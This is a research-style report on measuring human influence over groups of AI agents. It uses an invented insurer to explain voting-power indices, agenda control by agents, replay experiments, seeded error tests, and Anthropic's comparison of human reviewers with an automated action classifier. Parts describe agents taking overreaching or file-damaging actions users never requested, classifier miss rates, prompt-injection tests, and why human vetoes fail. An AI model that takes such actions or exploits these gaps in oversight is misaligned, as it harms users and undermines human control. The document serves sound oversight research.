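| 3 people and 2 independent agents | Any 3 members, which makes 10 groups: 1 with three people, 6 with two people and an agent, and 3 with one person and both agents | 37.5% | 60% |
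| 3 people and 2 agents that vote alike | 4 groups: the three people, or both agents with any one person | 25% | 50% |
| 3 people and 4 independent agents | Any 4 members, which makes 35 groups, 34 of them with at least one person | 31% | 43% |
| 3 people and 4 agents that vote alike | 1 group: the four agents | 0% | 0% |

Adding two agents cuts people's share from 60% to 43%, even if every agent votes independently. The rest of the loss comes from the agents agreeing with one another. For this panel's decisions, the last row is the end state of the RAND model.

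The fall from 60% to 50% is less serious than the fall to zero. On the five-member panel, the three employees can still win any vote if they vote together. On the seven-member panel with four agents that vote alike, even unanimous employees lose whenever they disagree with the agents.

Real agents probably fall somewhere between full independence and perfect agreement. Suppose the four agents vote as a bloc with probability c and independently the rest of the time. The chance that one employee's vote matters is then

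$$0.3125\,(1 - c)$$

because an employee's vote matters in 20 of 64 combinations when the agents are independent and in none when they vote as a bloc. If c is 0.7, the chance is about 9%. If c is 0.9, it is about 3%. To estimate c, the auditor should look at contested claims, since agents that all approve an obvious storm claim may simply all be right.

### Agents that choose the options

Agents can also determine the result without voting. Suppose the insurer could settle a burst-pipe claim in 6 ways, ranging from a full repair by the claimant's own builder to outright rejection. The agents choose 2 of these options, and 3 employees pick one of the two by majority vote. Only the employees vote, so the index gives them 100% of the power and the agents 0%. The minimal coalitions are all the possible pairs of employees, and none includes an agent.

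Yet the agents have most of the control. Suppose the employees all rank the 6 options in the same order. Only 5 of the 15 possible pairs include their favourite. By pairing an option with a worse one, the agents can make any option win except the employees' last choice. For example, if the agents show only the two worst options, the employees will vote unanimously for their fifth choice. If the majority's preferences were circular, so that each option would beat at least one other, the agents could make any of the 6 options win.

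Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people would not know about the options that the AI had excluded. The Carnegie Endowment lists agenda-setting among the democratic functions that cannot be outsourced without undermining what makes them worthwhile. A similar problem can arise with insurance claims. In Allianz's Project Nemo, for example, the employee who decides on payment is formally a decisive coalition of one, but relies on an agent's summary.

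The auditor can include agenda control by treating the choice of options as part of the decision. For a particular option to win, the agents must show it and two employees must vote for it. Every minimal coalition then consists of the agents and two employees, so the agents can veto any option. If we treat the agents as one member because they choose the pair jointly, they have 4 of the 10 swings, or 40% of the power instead of 0%. This probably still understates their influence, because the calculation covers one option at a time and leaves out their ability to choose what that option competes against.

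To make this correction, the auditor has to know that the other four options existed. The insurer could require the agents to log every option they considered, but the log would omit options they never generated. It could also ask employees to write down how they would settle a sample of claims before they see the agents' suggestions. The auditor can then count how often the employees' preferred option was missing from the agents' list. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

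### Objections to the method

Most decisions are not votes, and a yes-or-no index cannot represent a change in an amount, such as an employee raising an offer from $4,800 to $6,200. One solution is to set a threshold, such as whether the claimant receives at least $6,000, and calculate who could have secured that outcome, though the answer may depend on the threshold. Napel's survey *Voting Power* also points to ways of analysing influence in decisions with more than two outcomes.

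Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to many kinds of decision-making processes. This is plausible for coalitions, because we can ask who is able to settle a decision even if nobody votes. It is less plausible for swings, which require a definite list of members and rule for combining their choices. There may be no such rule when agents bargain with one another or when a payout results from several partial findings.

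It can also be hard to tell which members vote independently. Suppose one employee on the five-member panel always follows the agents' recommendation, and the two agents always agree with each other. Their three votes always win, so the other two employees have no power. The only minimal coalition now consists of two agents and one person. An auditor who looked only at its composition would record human participation in every decision, even though that person only adds a vote for the agents' view. It is therefore safest to calculate the index twice, once from the official membership and once counting anyone who almost never departs from the agents as part of their bloc. Such an employee may simply agree with the agents on the merits, so the second result is a lower bound on human power until an experiment shows whether the employee is agreeing or deferring.

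The most common objection is that the index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely. Political scientists have criticised this assumption in the study of elections, for example in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. The assumption also affects results for claims. If each member of the five-member panel independently approves 95% of claims, the chance that a given member's vote decides the outcome falls from 37.5% to about 1.4%. The Banzhaf index does not change, because each member still has 20% of the swings.

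Banzhaf replied that nobody can know in advance which combinations will occur most often, so a fair set of rules should give members an equal opportunity across all of them. He also compared voting power to the strength of a rope, which we measure at its breaking point even though the rope rarely breaks. The first reply works well for an insurer designing a new panel, but not for an auditor who has a year of voting records. The second still holds, because an employee's vote matters most on the claims that divide the panel. The auditor should therefore report both the index and the share of actual claims in which one different vote would have changed the result.

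That share still assumes that changing one person's vote would not change anyone else's. Banzhaf's definition includes this assumption, which is reasonable for a secret ballot. It is less reasonable for agents that read one another's messages, since they might respond to an employee's objection by changing their own votes or sending the claim back through the process. Only an experiment that changes a person's choice can show how the agents would respond.

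The method fits boards, panels and approval chains best, because they have known members, written rules and a clear outcome. The auditor can carry it out as follows:

1. Choose one type of decision and write down the rule that settles it, including what happens if the members cannot agree.
2. List everyone who votes, approves or chooses the options, whether human or AI.
3. Find the minimal coalitions for approving and for rejecting.
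4. Use past decisions to identify members who vote alike.
5. Calculate both versions of the Banzhaf measure, with those members first as individuals and then as a bloc, and publish the range.

A computer can check every combination for a small panel, but if all 40 of the insurer's agents and all 8 of its staff voted, there would be about 281 trillion. Napel's survey covers methods for groups of this size, including Monte Carlo approximation, which estimates the index from a random sample of combinations.

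### Participation thresholds and agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. These minimums would depend on how much legitimacy and reversibility each domain requires. They also suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include coalition composition as a measurable dimension of AI risk.

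Suppose the seven-member panel had such a threshold, so that a claim needed the approval of at least one employee as well as a majority. If the four agents still vote alike, people's share of the power rises from 0% to 30%. If the insurer requires two employees, it rises to 60%. But the three employees still cannot approve a claim alone, because they have only 3 of the 4 votes they need. The threshold therefore lets people stop the agents from paying a claim, but not overrule them when they refuse to pay.

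An insurer may do the most harm by wrongly refusing a claim, so a threshold should come with a power to override the agents. If the agents on the panel still needed one employee's support to approve a claim, but any two employees could approve one over the agents' objection, people's share would be 75%.

RAND's other recommendations concern measurement. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to develop benchmarks that show when AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape the options people see. They also want organisations to track the composition of coalitions over time, because each change may not look catastrophic on its own, and to check whether they could restore human decision-making if needed.

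In June 2026, Boudreaux said that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. These are easier to observe than coalitions, but a change in the override rate is as hard to interpret as a change in the interruption rate.

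An audit of the model alone would also miss much of what determines human influence. When the same agents vote alike, people have 50% of the power on the five-member panel and none on the seven-member panel. Tests of a new model could measure how often its copies agree on contested cases and how readily people defer to it. But the number of seats, the voting rule and the choice of options depend on the organisation that deploys it, so each deployment needs its own audit.

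## Testing by experiment whether people change what a group of agents does

Participation logs and voting rules don't show what would have happened if a person had given different input. Suppose a claims handler at the invented insurer objects to a $4,800 payment and the agents raise it to $6,200. The log records an objection followed by a change, but the agents might have raised the figure anyway when the roofer's invoice arrived. An approval is even weaker evidence of influence, because the outcome might have been the same without it.

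Measuring effective influence takes an experiment that compares the outcome when a person's input reaches the agents with the outcome when someone withholds or alters it, while keeping everything else the same. Simply comparing claims that drew an objection with claims that didn't can't show whether the objections caused the revisions, because staff object to doubtful claims, and agents may be more likely to revise those whether or not anyone objects.

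### How far records and opinions can go

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to infer human influence from records alone. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so Li took regular posting as a sign that an agent was running by itself and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting it. Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. A security breach closed the site for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after it reopened.

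This is good evidence that timing reflects how much attention owners pay to their agents, but weaker evidence that owners change what the agents write. Li found no significant association between irregular timing and textual signs of human prompting, such as promotional language. An owner who prompts a post may get the same text that the agent would have written an hour later. Another owner may write the agent's personality file and never return, and that agent counts as autonomous even though the file shapes everything it posts.

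Asking people how well agents served them is not reliable either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene after an initial interview. In two of the four versions of the market run in parallel, the company randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

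The participants' own instructions had less visible effect. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the chance of a sale, or the sale price once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices. An agent can follow an instruction visibly without getting a different result. One participant told his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so at length. But participants chose their own bargaining instructions, and those who wanted aggression also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, so assigning the instructions at random would have given a clearer answer. With 69 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

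### A randomised test

The invented insurer can test whether objections from its staff change what the agents decide:

1. Collect closed claims in which an employee objected to the agents' proposal, along with the text of each objection.
2. Restore the file, the instructions, the model versions and the agents' memory to their state just before the objection.
3. Disconnect payments, letters and all other outside messages, so that the test cannot affect a claimant.
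4. Pass the objection on for a random half of the claims, withhold it for the other half, and let the agents finish.
5. Have someone who does not know which half a claim was in compare the new outcome with the agents' original proposal.

The auditor should decide in advance what counts as a change, such as a difference of more than $100. Random assignment spreads doubtful claims, large claims and careless objections evenly across the two halves, apart from chance differences.

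Suppose the insurer replays 400 claims. The outcome changes in 46 of the 200 claims where the agents receive the objection and in 30 of the 200 where they do not. These invented rates are 23% and 15%, a difference of 8 percentage points. If p₁ and p₀ are the two rates and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of claims, the 95% confidence interval is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

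which gives about 0.4 to 15.6 points. The 30 changes without an objection occur because agents do not always reach the same answer twice. Without that comparison, the insurer could claim that staff objections change 23% of outcomes. The better estimate is 8%, or about one objection in 12, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no influence to roughly one objection in six.

A test of this size would miss a real effect of 8 points nearly half the time. The insurer would need about 370 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The insurer could also replay all 400 claims under both conditions. With the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 2.6 to 13.4 points, and it would narrow further if the same claims tend to change in both conditions.

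A third group, in which the agents receive only a neutral request to check the claim again, shows whether the employee's reasons matter. If this request changes as many outcomes as a real objection does, the reasons add nothing. The auditor can also alter the content of the objection, for example by asking for $5,500 instead of $6,200, and see whether the payout changes to match. Some of the altered objections should be wrong, because agents that accept every objection give staff a great deal of influence but may make worse decisions.

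The auditor can test the influence of other groups of people in the same way, by replaying claims with and without a manager's new instruction or a claimant's second letter. This measures only the effect of input that people give. To find out whether staff notice errors in the first place, the auditor has to plant some in a seeded test.

### Who moves towards whom

When people and agents work together for a long time, they influence each other, and the final level of agreement does not show who gave way. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a description game. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired the players at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure, a tangram made of seven flat pieces. Each player wrote a sentence describing it, then saw their partner's sentence and a score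 for how similar the two were. More similar descriptions earned more money. The players knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

The experimenters varied the share of agents and measured agreement as the average similarity of the players' final descriptions. To find out who had moved, they compared each player's first and last descriptions with the other side's starting point:

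$$\Delta_i = d\big(e_i^{(1)}, c^{(1)}\big) - d\big(e_i^{(40)}, c^{(1)}\big)$$

In this formula, e is a numerical representation of player i's description in round 1 or 40, c is the average first-round description on the other side (agents if i is a person, people if i is an agent), and d is the distance between them. A positive value means the player ended up closer to where the other side began. The two middle columns of the table follow from the random pairing.

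| Agents among the 24 players | Final agreement | Chance that a person's partner is an agent | Chance that an agent's partner is a person | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0.695 | 0% | No agents | No agents |
| 3 (12.5%) | About 0.75 | 13% | 91% | Agents, but not significantly |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | 35% | 70% | People |
| 12 (50%) | About 0.59 | 52% | 52% | People |
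| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | 78% | 26% | People |

Agreement rose slightly with a few agents, fell sharply with more, and recovered when agents were a large majority. The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally strongly, but on different things. The shared description used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, but was a list of triangles and squares with 18. People in the group with 18 agents also reported less agreement with the description their group had settled on.

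People who simply copy their partners will drift towards whomever they meet most often. This could explain the result with 18 agents, but not the result with 12, where people and agents met each other equally often and people still moved further. People again moved further with 8 agents, even though they met agents in only about a third of rounds, while agents met people in more than two thirds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' descriptions, which started out similar and changed less from round to round than people's did.

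A similar difference could arise between two teams at the invented insurer. Each starts with 100 disagreements between staff and agents and resolves 90 of them. In one team, the agents adopt the employee's figure 80 times and the employee adopts theirs 10 times. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Both teams report 90% agreement. To tell them apart, the auditor has to record each side's answer before it sees the other's, then count how often each side changes its answer. These changes don't prove influence, since both sides may be responding to a new invoice. The auditor should therefore also withhold each side's answer from the other in some cases, chosen at random.

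A serious weakness of the experiment is that, judging by the headcounts, it had only one group for each share of agents. Players in a group affect one another, so 24 of them do not provide 24 independent observations, and the reported significance levels probably overstate how certain the differences are. A chance phrase in an early round could have changed what a whole group did.

The percentages also do not transfer to other systems. When the experimenters used a weaker model for the 8 agents, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725. When they instead told the original agents to keep to their own wording, agreement fell, and the ratio of the agents' influence on the shared description's ideas to their influence on its vocabulary more than doubled. An insurer could therefore change who gives way by editing a prompt, without changing the number of agents or anyone's formal authority.

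### Which agents steer the rest

A person who tries to influence a group of agents also competes with the agents' influence on one another. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) measured this influence in a game with no right answers. A typical group had 24 agents, 8 each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent's memory held 20 labels, and the experimenters filled it at the start with copies of a meaningless five-letter string assigned to the agent's model. In each step, one random agent said a label, and another added that label to its memory and dropped its oldest one. The game continued until the group agreed or time ran out.

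In each of seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often over 108 trials. In the Gemma 4 family, it won 78% of trials, against a third expected by chance. In groups with only two models, Claude Opus 5's label beat Claude Haiku 4.5's in 39 of 48 trials. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, with no clear leader.

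Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how strongly each model repeats the majority of what it remembers. With two labels, if a share m of an agent's memory is one label, their formula for the chance that it says that label is

$$x = m + w\,m(1-m)(2m-1)$$

where w is the model's "assertion strength". If 60% of the memory is one label, an agent with w = 0 says it 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with w = 2.52, says it 72% of the time, and the largest, with w = 3.44, about 77%. The larger model's label is therefore harder to dislodge. The experimenters estimated w from the same trials that it is meant to explain, so the fit shows consistency and does not yet predict the winner in advance.

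This suggests that replacing one of the insurer's agents with a stronger model could change how all the agents classify ambiguous claims, even if the new agent has no additional permissions. The auditor should repeat the replay test after such a replacement.

### Whether early choices correct themselves

Early decisions can also steer later ones. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents, one after another, recommend unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' choices. Another 16 groups of 720 saw how often earlier agents in their own group had recommended each song. In half of those 16 groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

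The independent group shows which songs a model favours without social pressure. The first 30 agents' choices predicted those of later agents better than these independent preferences did, for all 13 models when the list was in order of popularity and for 12 of the 13 when the order was random. This is evidence against the preferences determining success, which would make the same songs do well everywhere. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B with ordered lists, later agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and only 0.118 with independent preferences.

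To see whether groups recovered from bad starts, Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each run. Recommendations in the second half were not reliably closer to the agents' independent preferences. In Music Lab, a 2006 experiment with people, later choices did move closer to independent preferences in 15 of 16 groups. The comparison is only suggestive, because people listened to different songs and chose which to download. The agents might also correct themselves over longer runs. Models that scored higher on a general capability index departed less from their independent preferences, so newer models may herd less, but being less susceptible did not ensure that they corrected themselves.

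If the insurer's agents consult past decisions, the timing of human input would matter. A correction to the tenth burst-pipe claim might affect hundreds of later ones, while the same correction to the 500th might affect only that claim. Neither October experiment included people, so neither shows whether a person could redirect a group or stop a cascade. Agents might give more weight to a person than to one another, or a single message from a person might have little effect among hundreds from agents. To find out, an auditor would have to deliver the same correction early in some runs and late in others.

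### Repeating the whole run

Randomising individual claims does not work when earlier claims affect later ones. An objection to one claim may enter the agents' shared memory and change the outcome of a second claim, even if the auditor withheld the objection to that second claim. The solution is to run separate copies of the whole system and randomise the copies instead of the claims.

Suppose the insurer sets up 20 copies, each of which processes the same 500 burst-pipe claims. In 10 copies, an employee corrects the intake agent's description of an early claim. In the other 10, nobody does. The copies with the correction reject 18% of claims on average and those without it 26%, again a difference of 8 points. If rejection rates vary between copies with a standard deviation of 6 points in both groups, the 95% interval is about 2.4 to 13.6 points. An auditor who treated the 5,000 claims in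 each group as independent would get 6.4 to 9.6, which is far too precise. (All of these figures are invented.)

Parallel copies also show how much the outcome varies when nobody intervenes. If two copies with identical inputs often differ by 8 points, a single before-and-after comparison cannot show that a correction worked. Project Deal, with four markets, and the song experiment, with 16 groups, allow comparisons between copies, but the description game does not because it had only one group for each share of agents.

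### From games to deployed systems

Laboratory games can show that a mechanism exists and help find its causes, but not how strong it is at an insurer. The labels and tangrams had no correct answer, whereas a policy either covers a burst pipe or does not. Players met at random and had equal status, but claims pass through fixed stages and an employee may have authority over the agents. That authority could make the agents yield more readily than in the description game, but the insurer might have instructed them to resist changes that raise costs.

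Replaying the insurer's own claims removes only some of these differences. The repair firm's agent is outside the test, claimants cannot reply, and agents may behave differently if old dates or disconnected payments reveal that the case is not real. A live version can avoid several of these problems without harming anyone. When an employee objects, the system makes two copies of the claim. One copy receives the objection and determines what the claimant gets. The other continues without the objection, disconnected from payments and letters, and is used only for comparison. The auditor needs many claims and some repeated runs to separate the effect of objections from ordinary variation.

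A good result on routine claims may still say little about rare, contested ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims in each half of the invented replay test were contested, with large sums and conflicting expert reports. The same totals could then break down as follows:

| Claims | Changed with the objection | Changed without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 44 of 180 (24%) | 26 of 180 (14%) | +10 points |
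| Contested | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | −10 points |
| All | 46 of 200 (23%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | +8 points |

The overall result would suggest that staff have some influence, but there is no sign of it where the most money is at stake. With only 20 contested claims in each half, the interval for that difference runs from about −32 to +12 points, so the test could not show whether staff influence those claims.

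Staff influence may differ on contested claims. Agents may be less likely to change a proposal when several of them have already endorsed it, and staff may write weaker objections when the evidence is complex. Contested claims may also pass through extra agents that reverse a correction. The Banzhaf index cannot measure any of these effects. The auditor should therefore make contested claims a far larger share of the test than of the caseload, and report their results separately. If the insurer has too few on file, specialists can construct realistic ones, though invented disputes may be more clear-cut than real ones.

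## Testing whether people can block an action or stop the agents

The replay test starts from objections staff have made, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. A veto can fail before the agents receive any objection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. For the button to stop a wrong rejection at the invented insurer, the claim has to reach a person, the person has to recognise the error, the order has to arrive while the decision is still reversible, and the agents have to comply.

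### The parts of a veto

The auditor can measure each of these as a rate and multiply them:

$$V = r \times d \times t \times c$$

Here r is the share of wrong claims that reach a person, d is the share of those in which the person recognises the error, t is the share of recognised errors that are still reversible when the order arrives, and c is the share of timely orders that the agents carry out. Suppose 500 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims come out wrong. All the figures in the table are invented:

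| Part of the veto | Rate | Wrong claims remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The claim reaches a person | 20% | 100 of 500 |
| The person recognises the error | 30% | 30 of 100 |
| The order arrives in time | 60% | 18 of 30 |
| The agents comply | 100% | 18 of 18 |

People therefore stop 18 of 500 wrong claims, or 3.6%, although staff may block anything they see and the agents obey every timely order.

The insurer can also use the breakdown to estimate the gain from each improvement. Perfect recognition would raise the result to only 12%, because most wrong claims would still reach nobody and many orders would still come too late. Holding every letter and payment for a day might bring t close to 100% and the result to 6%, without requiring anyone to be more attentive. Sending every claim to staff would seem to raise the result to 18%, but only if they still recognised 30% of errors with five times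 the work.

To estimate r, specialists can reassess a random sample of finished claims, including those decided automatically. The participation log shows which of the wrongly decided claims a person saw in time. To estimate t, the auditor compares the time of each order with the time the letter was sent or the money was transferred. This comparison should cover only errors that staff recognised. Subtle errors take longer to spot, so the time available to reverse a claim may be long enough for the average claim but too short for difficult ones.

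### Running a seeded test

Errors that staff missed leave no trace in the record, so measuring d requires a seeded test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such tests under the name "canaries". The insurer could run one as follows:

1. Specialists write 100 wrong claims that copy the errors found in real ones, such as an intake record that turns a burst pipe into slow seepage.
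2. The insurer uses fictional claimants and disables payments and letters for these files, so that a missed error affects nobody.
3. Over two months, the files enter the normal queue, about one for every 40 real claims that staff review. Staff know that such tests take place but not which files belong to them.
4. For each file, the auditor records whether the employee objected, whether the objection identified the error, and how many claims the employee had already reviewed that day.

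If staff catch 30 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Even if the other three rates were exact, people could be stopping anywhere from 2.5% to 4.7% of wrong claims.

The auditor also needs to know how often staff object to correct claims. An employee who objected to 30% of claims at random would catch 30% of the errors, but the objections wouldn't help identify which claims were wrong. If staff catch 30% of the errors and object to only 2% of the correct claims, they are distinguishing between the two, though they still miss most errors.

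Crude planted errors make staff look more vigilant than they are. So do frequent ones, because people search harder when they expect to find something. The test is also poorly suited to judging individuals. With 8 staff, each person sees 12 or 13 planted errors, and someone who catches 4 of 12 could have a true detection rate from about 10% to 65%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers can use for other purposes such as performance reviews. They also mention Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people work towards it. For example, staff whose bonus depended on catching planted errors would learn to recognise them.

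### Approval rates and vigilance

Many organisations have only an approval rate, which is no substitute for a seeded test. If b is the share of proposals that are wrong and f is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer blocks, the approval rate is

$$A = 1 - \big[\,b\,d + (1-b)\,f\,\big]$$

A reviewer's approval rate alone doesn't show what share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer never blocks a correct proposal and approves 97% of all proposals. That reviewer could be catching every error when 3% of proposals are wrong, or only a tenth of the errors when 30% are wrong. If the agents made no mistakes, even a very careful reviewer would approve everything.

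Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, in which the agent asks to run a particular command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The difference between the two rates is good evidence that users are willing to object, but weaker evidence that they approve commands carelessly, since someone may reject a safe plan just because they want the work done another way.

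Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention after many approval requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems allow for the possibility that repeated approval reflects fatigue rather than preference. Tired people may also turn the requests off, which lowers r instead of d. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

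*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to judge the action. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only reports of damage, so it can't be used to estimate how often review succeeds.

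Better wording of the prompt may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. At the insurer, a rejection for slow seepage looks correct on the approval screen, but the photograph of the burst pipe is in a file that only the intake agent opened. An auditor who finds a low d should therefore check whether the employee could have recognised the error from what was on the screen, because more vigilance would not help if they couldn't.

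### Anthropic's comparison of people with an automated check

Anthropic ran what amounts to a large seeded test before it changed Claude Code's default. In the new default, auto mode, a classifier model reviews each action and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded what the tester did.

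The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

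People can serve as a backup only if they catch commands that the check allows. Testers caught 6 of these 116 commands, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. People and the check therefore tended to miss the same commands, and adding testers to the check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. With only six cases, the size of this overlap is uncertain.

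Testers' detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop may be due to fatigue, but the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. An auditor can separate these explanations by randomizing when in the day each employee sees a planted error.

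If fatigue is responsible, sending more cases to people can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The routine referrals use up attention needed to catch the dangerous action. In the insurer's veto, this means r and d are not independent. Suppose the insurer doubles the share of wrong claims that reach staff from 20% to 40%, and recognition drops from 30% to 12% as a result. People then stop 2.9% of wrong claims instead of 3.6%. Doubling the share helps only if recognition stays above 15%.

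Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they pay better attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, could never do, or had to ask about. They saw fewer prompts about overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task required, than people using the other designs, but they approved a larger share of the overreach they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because they saw prompts only for the kinds of action their own rules had singled out. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

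### Should the automated check be the default?

Anthropic concluded that it should, and auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent and built the check. It also commissioned the study. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes.

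The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, not in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. People may well be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Even if developers caught three times as many such commands in their own code, they would catch about 41%, still less than half of what the check caught.

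Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each group, and a model graded the harm.

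Apollo Research, an outside safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, Trajectory Labs planted hidden instructions in web pages and other content, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This result is little evidence of how well the check itself works, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even against recent Claude models running without it.

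On this evidence, the automated check is a better guard against dangerous commands than a person clicking through prompts. But it would probably miss some other errors, such as wrongly rejecting a claim for a burst pipe, which destroys no data and breaks no security rule. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, although the published data cover only Claude Code.

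The check can reduce harmful actions without increasing human influence, because when it blocks a command, the outcome no longer depends on whether the user was paying attention. Users can still turn the mode off, interrupt, add rules about what the check must always refuse, or answer when the agent asks for permission after a block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. An auditor can test these controls like any other standing instruction, by replaying sessions with and without a user's rule.

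Judging by the study, users lose little by giving up the prompts, which let them stop only about one dangerous command in seven. But the check's default rules come from Anthropic, so the company now has more say over what counts as dangerous. This is a good exchange for users who share its view of harm, but those who don't will have to write their own rules. An auditor should find out how many do, and report both the share of harmful actions that are stopped by any means and the share that people stop.

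Keeping an ineffective human check has its own risks. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it. It cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. Each of the insurer's 8 staff signs off on about 250 claims a month and catches fewer than a third of the errors in them. When a wrongly rejected claimant sues, the file will show that one of these staff approved the decision.

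### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues also believe that people approve agents' actions without scrutiny, but they would change the reviewers' work before giving up on the reviewers. They argue that oversight wears down the abilities it relies on, by tiring reviewers in the short term and eroding their skills in the long term. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later agents will then produce more of these summaries, and approval rates will rise while recognition falls.

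Some of their remedies make reviewers think before deciding. Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Other remedies reduce the demands on reviewers' attention, such as having the agent finish a whole unit of work before presenting it for review, or using automated checks for anything that requires no judgement. Employers can also enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, drop output targets, and keep reviewers independent of anyone who benefits from an approval. If a reviewer misses a deliberately planted error, that can trigger a break or retraining.

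The paper is a position paper whose remedies come from earlier research on automation. Nobody has yet tested them all together on people who oversee agents. Anthropic's study doesn't settle whether they work, because it tested people under the very conditions in which Mitchell and colleagues expect human reviewers to fail: long sessions, many routine prompts and one dangerous command. A fairer test would compare the automated check with reviewers who saw few cases, took breaks and committed to a view first.

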